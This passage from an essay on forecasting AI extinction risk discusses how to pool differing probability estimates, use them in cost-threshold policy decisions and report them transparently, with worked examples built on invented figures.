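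The essay also gives reasons to think that AI risk estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. The log score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that happens, and Narayanan and Kapoor say this makes it rational to report the high end of one's range. In a footnote they say, more accurately, that the score rewards reporting the mean. Someone who finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% equally plausible should report the mean, 0.37%. That is well above the middle value, but it isn't inflated, because it is the overall probability those beliefs imply.

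Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is low.

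In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger defends publishing numbers because policy debates already depend on unstated forecasts. Economists have regularly surveyed forecasters about the economy since the 1960s, and Karger wants a similar record for existential risk so that people can say where they disagree with it. Karger also concedes that researchers don't know how to elicit very low probabilities, and that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box" number without an explanation.

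Narayanan and Kapoor are right that 8.5% alone could never justify a restrictive law. But a government that publishes no estimate still has to act on some judgment of the risk. If a precaution is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 5%, a government that rejects it because of its cost is acting as though the risk is no higher than 5%.

### Scenarios and ranges instead of one probability

In their 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios, not as precise figures to optimize around. They suggest that governments should prepare for AI scenarios that are plausible, serious and neglected, just as defense planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

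It also recommends deciding in advance which observations would make planners reconsider, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Forecasts should also be conditional on policy choices where possible, because a government can learn little from a 20% chance of some event about whether a particular action would reduce that chance.

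This advice suits cheap preparations, such as writing an emergency plan, although even calling a scenario plausible is a rough judgment of its probability. It is less helpful for expensive preparations, because a government that can afford to prepare for only one of two scenarios has to judge which matters more, and that depends partly on how likely each one is.

*CSET's Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research center at Georgetown University, proposes reporting two numbers. Suppose someone knows that one side of a die has a star and that three others might. They could report 1/6, for the side they are sure of, and 4/6, for every side that could have one. The gap between the numbers shows how much they don't know. But if a bet is worth taking only when the chance of a star is above one half, the two numbers don't settle whether to take it. Similarly, a range of 0.4% to 20% doesn't settle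 whether to take a precaution that is worth taking only if the risk is above 5%.

### From a pooled figure to a decision

Suppose a precaution costs C, a catastrophe would cost L, and the precaution removes a share r of the risk. For a decision-maker who wants to minimize expected loss, it pays if the probability p is high enough:

p × r × L > C, or p > C/(r × L)

A precaution that costs 5 units and removes all of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 100 is worth taking if the probability of the catastrophe is above 5%. The linear pool of the three invented estimates (8.5%) is above this threshold, but the logarithmic pool (3.6%) isn't. If the precaution removes only half of the risk, the threshold rises to 10%, and both pools are below it.

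The arithmetic mean is the right average for calculating expected loss when exactly one of the estimates is correct. Without the precaution, the three estimates imply expected losses of 0.4, 5 and 20 units. If they are equally credible, the average is about 8.5 units, which is more than the 5 units the precaution costs.

If the three figures are people's opinions, expected loss doesn't determine how to combine them. For example, if they are noisy guesses at the same answer, with errors that are symmetrical in log odds, the linear pool would overstate the risk. The decision-maker should choose the pooling rule that best fits the sources, regardless of the size of the loss, and then multiply the pooled probability by the loss.

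Someone who can't decide between these two readings can average the results, weighted by their confidence in each. Equal weights give 6.0%, which favors buying the precaution, as does any weight above about 29% on the rival-possibilities reading.

The choice of pooling rule doesn't affect some decisions. Under all three estimates, a precaution is worth taking if it is justified at any risk above 0.3%, but not if it is justified only above 25%. One of the skeptics in the collaboration similarly wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%.

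A pooled figure also hides the value of learning more. Suppose the three estimates are rival possibilities and the decision-maker could find out which is right before paying. They would save the 5 units if the answer was 0.4%, which would reduce the average cost from 5 units to about 3.5. Research that gave the answer would therefore be worth up to 1.5 units. If all three sources had given 8.5%, finding out which was right would be worth nothing.

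The single figure can even lead to the wrong decision if the precaution works better in some cases than in others. Suppose it removes all of the risk if the reference class or the survey is right, but only a tenth if the threat model is right, because very capable AI systems could get around it. The precaution then removes 0.4, 5 or 2 percentage points of risk, an average of 2.5, which isn't worth 5 units. Someone who knew only the pooled risk of 8.5% and the average effectiveness of 70% would multiply them, get 5.9 percentage points and buy the precaution.

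### What to publish beside the figure

A decision with a threshold needs a single probability, so it makes sense to report one, but other people can use it only if they can see how it was reached. A short table would be enough to show this for the invented example.

| What to publish | Entry for the invented example |
|---|---|
| Event, deadline and condition | AI causes human extinction by 2100, unconditional |
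| Separate estimates | reference class 0.4%, survey 5%, threat model 20%, each with its date |
| How the sources relate | treated as equally credible rival possibilities |
| Main result | 8.5% (linear pool, equal weights) |
| Result under the other rule | 3.6% (logarithmic pool) |
| Result if the other two sources already include the base rate | 12.5% (linear) or 10.3% (logarithmic) |
| Effect on the decision | the linear pool favors a fully effective precaution that pays above 5%, and the logarithmic pool doesn't |

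When reporting survey results, the publisher should also give the exact wording of the question, so that nobody mistakes a predicted share of votes for a probability, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first did. If the sources are people, the publisher should say whether they gave independent impressions or all-things-considered estimates, and include every individual answer where possible. Readers who disagree with the weights can then recalculate the result with their own.
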